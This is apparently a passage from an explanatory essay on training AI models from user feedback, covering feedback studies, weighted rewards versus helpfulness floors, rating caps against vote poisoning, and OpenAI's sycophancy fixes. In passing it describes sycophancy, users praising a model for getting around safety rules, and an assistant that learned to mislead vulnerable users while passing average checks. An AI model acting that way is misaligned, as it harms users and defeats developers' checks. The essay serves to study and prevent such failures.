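Users also give feedback in their own words, such as "That's wrong" or a rephrased request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations and labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users give this kind of feedback far more often than thumbs ratings, and they often explain what went wrong.

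They proved harder to use in training. When Liu and colleagues had a language model look for feedback, it found only 36 percent of the cases in the fully labelled conversations, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised a model for helping them get around its safety rules, so a developer who rewarded all praise would reward those answers too.

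Liu and colleagues treated praise as a thumbs-up and complaints as a thumbs-down, and trained two small models on these labels with KTO. One model improved barely or not at all on short test questions and got worse on longer ones. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the prompts whose answers had drawn complaints, either from scratch or using the complaint. Training on the answers that used the complaint gave better results than training on those written from scratch in three of four comparisons on the short questions, but worse results in all four on the longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already stated clearly what the user wanted, so a model that had learned to guess at unstated wishes followed the questions less closely.

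Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but the usual evaluations miss its value. They had a large and a small model revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small one. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

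The size of this gain is uncertain. The test measured whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read it. People who checked the automatic verdicts on real conversations agreed with them only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much better, at 0.81, on answers where the researchers had inserted errors. Even there, the judge chose the corrected answer only 55 percent of the time for the large model. That supports the criticism of AI judges, which also scored the tests in the earlier study.

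The two papers can be reconciled because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise individual answers but didn't train them on the revisions. A complaint about an answer can help fix that answer without improving the model's answers to other questions.

A user's complaint may not apply to other people with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person may still want cheese. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort complaints, it classified only 47.9 percent as applying to every user. A developer could save the rest as preferences for the person who expressed them, instead of training everyone's assistant on them.

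### Weighted sums and floors

A developer who does train on predicted ratings has to combine them with other rewards. With a weighted sum, a more appealing answer can outscore a more helpful one. The developer can instead set a floor for helpfulness, exclude answers below it, and choose the most appealing of the rest. This example weights helpfulness at 0.7 and appeal at 0.3, and sets the floor at 0.75.

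| | Helpfulness | Appeal | Weighted sum | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | No |

B has the higher weighted sum, because its extra appeal adds 0.12 and its lower helpfulness subtracts 0.07. The floor excludes B, so A wins. A would also have the higher weighted sum if appeal were weighted below 0.2, but an answer with enough appeal could still beat A at many of those weights.

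Han and colleagues suggested such a constraint to stop the repeated goodbyes. They expect a helpfulness score to allow "bye" when the user is leaving but not in reply to gibberish. They didn't test the idea, and instead limited the problem by trying several weights for predicted hearts.

A floor gives the assistant no reason to be more helpful than the floor requires. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.76 and an appeal of 0.4 would beat A, even though A is more helpful. Some questions are also so hard that no answer reaches 0.75. The developer could then set the floor relative to the most helpful available answer, for example by excluding any answer that scores more than 0.05 below it on helpfulness.

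The floor should apply to each answer, because an average can hide serious failures. If an assistant's helpfulness is 0.8 with 98 percent of users and 0.2 with the other 2 percent, its average is still 0.788, and it would pass even if the 2 percent were vulnerable people whom it had learned to mislead. A floor also depends on the model that scores helpfulness. When Williams and colleagues used a model to filter out harmful conversations, it missed subtle manipulation, and a model scoring helpfulness could miss it too.

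### Limiting influence and checking outcomes

Capping the number of ratings per person makes vote poisoning harder and keeps a few enthusiasts from defining good answers for everyone. If one user gives 200 hearts and 100 others give one each, the enthusiast supplies two-thirds of the data. With a cap of five per person, that share falls below 5 percent. Meta's researchers left adversarial ratings in their training data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A safety reward offers little protection against a false claim that doesn't look unsafe.

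Developers also need checks that play no part in training. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final answer, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new model produced prohibited content. This estimate doesn't depend on which users choose to leave ratings. The same approach could measure undeserved praise or false claims of success, as long as the developer doesn't use those labels as a reward.

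### What OpenAI has changed since April 2025

In its first account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In its second account, it committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

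OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that, in early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users. If the tests defined sycophancy much as GPT-5's training reward did, the improvement partly reflects training the model to meet the tests' own definition. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that reduced undesirable answers to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI made the update with more than 170 mental health experts, who gave it a standard that didn't depend on what users enjoyed.

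In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting that in December 2025, under commercial pressure, Sam Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Tangermann interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The quoted words don't establish that, since using the signals to find faults would also be a better use of them.

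OpenAI has also given users more control over tone. Fortune reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 let users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth, and that OpenAI told users it had considered their fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing these models. People who want a warmer assistant can have one without changing everyone else's. The developer still has to check that the friendly setting doesn't also make the assistant agree with users more.

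OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant reports that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in its online experiments. The company said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two sets of results differed. The card's description of the training data mentions information that users provide, but doesn't specify whether that includes ratings or how much weight they get.
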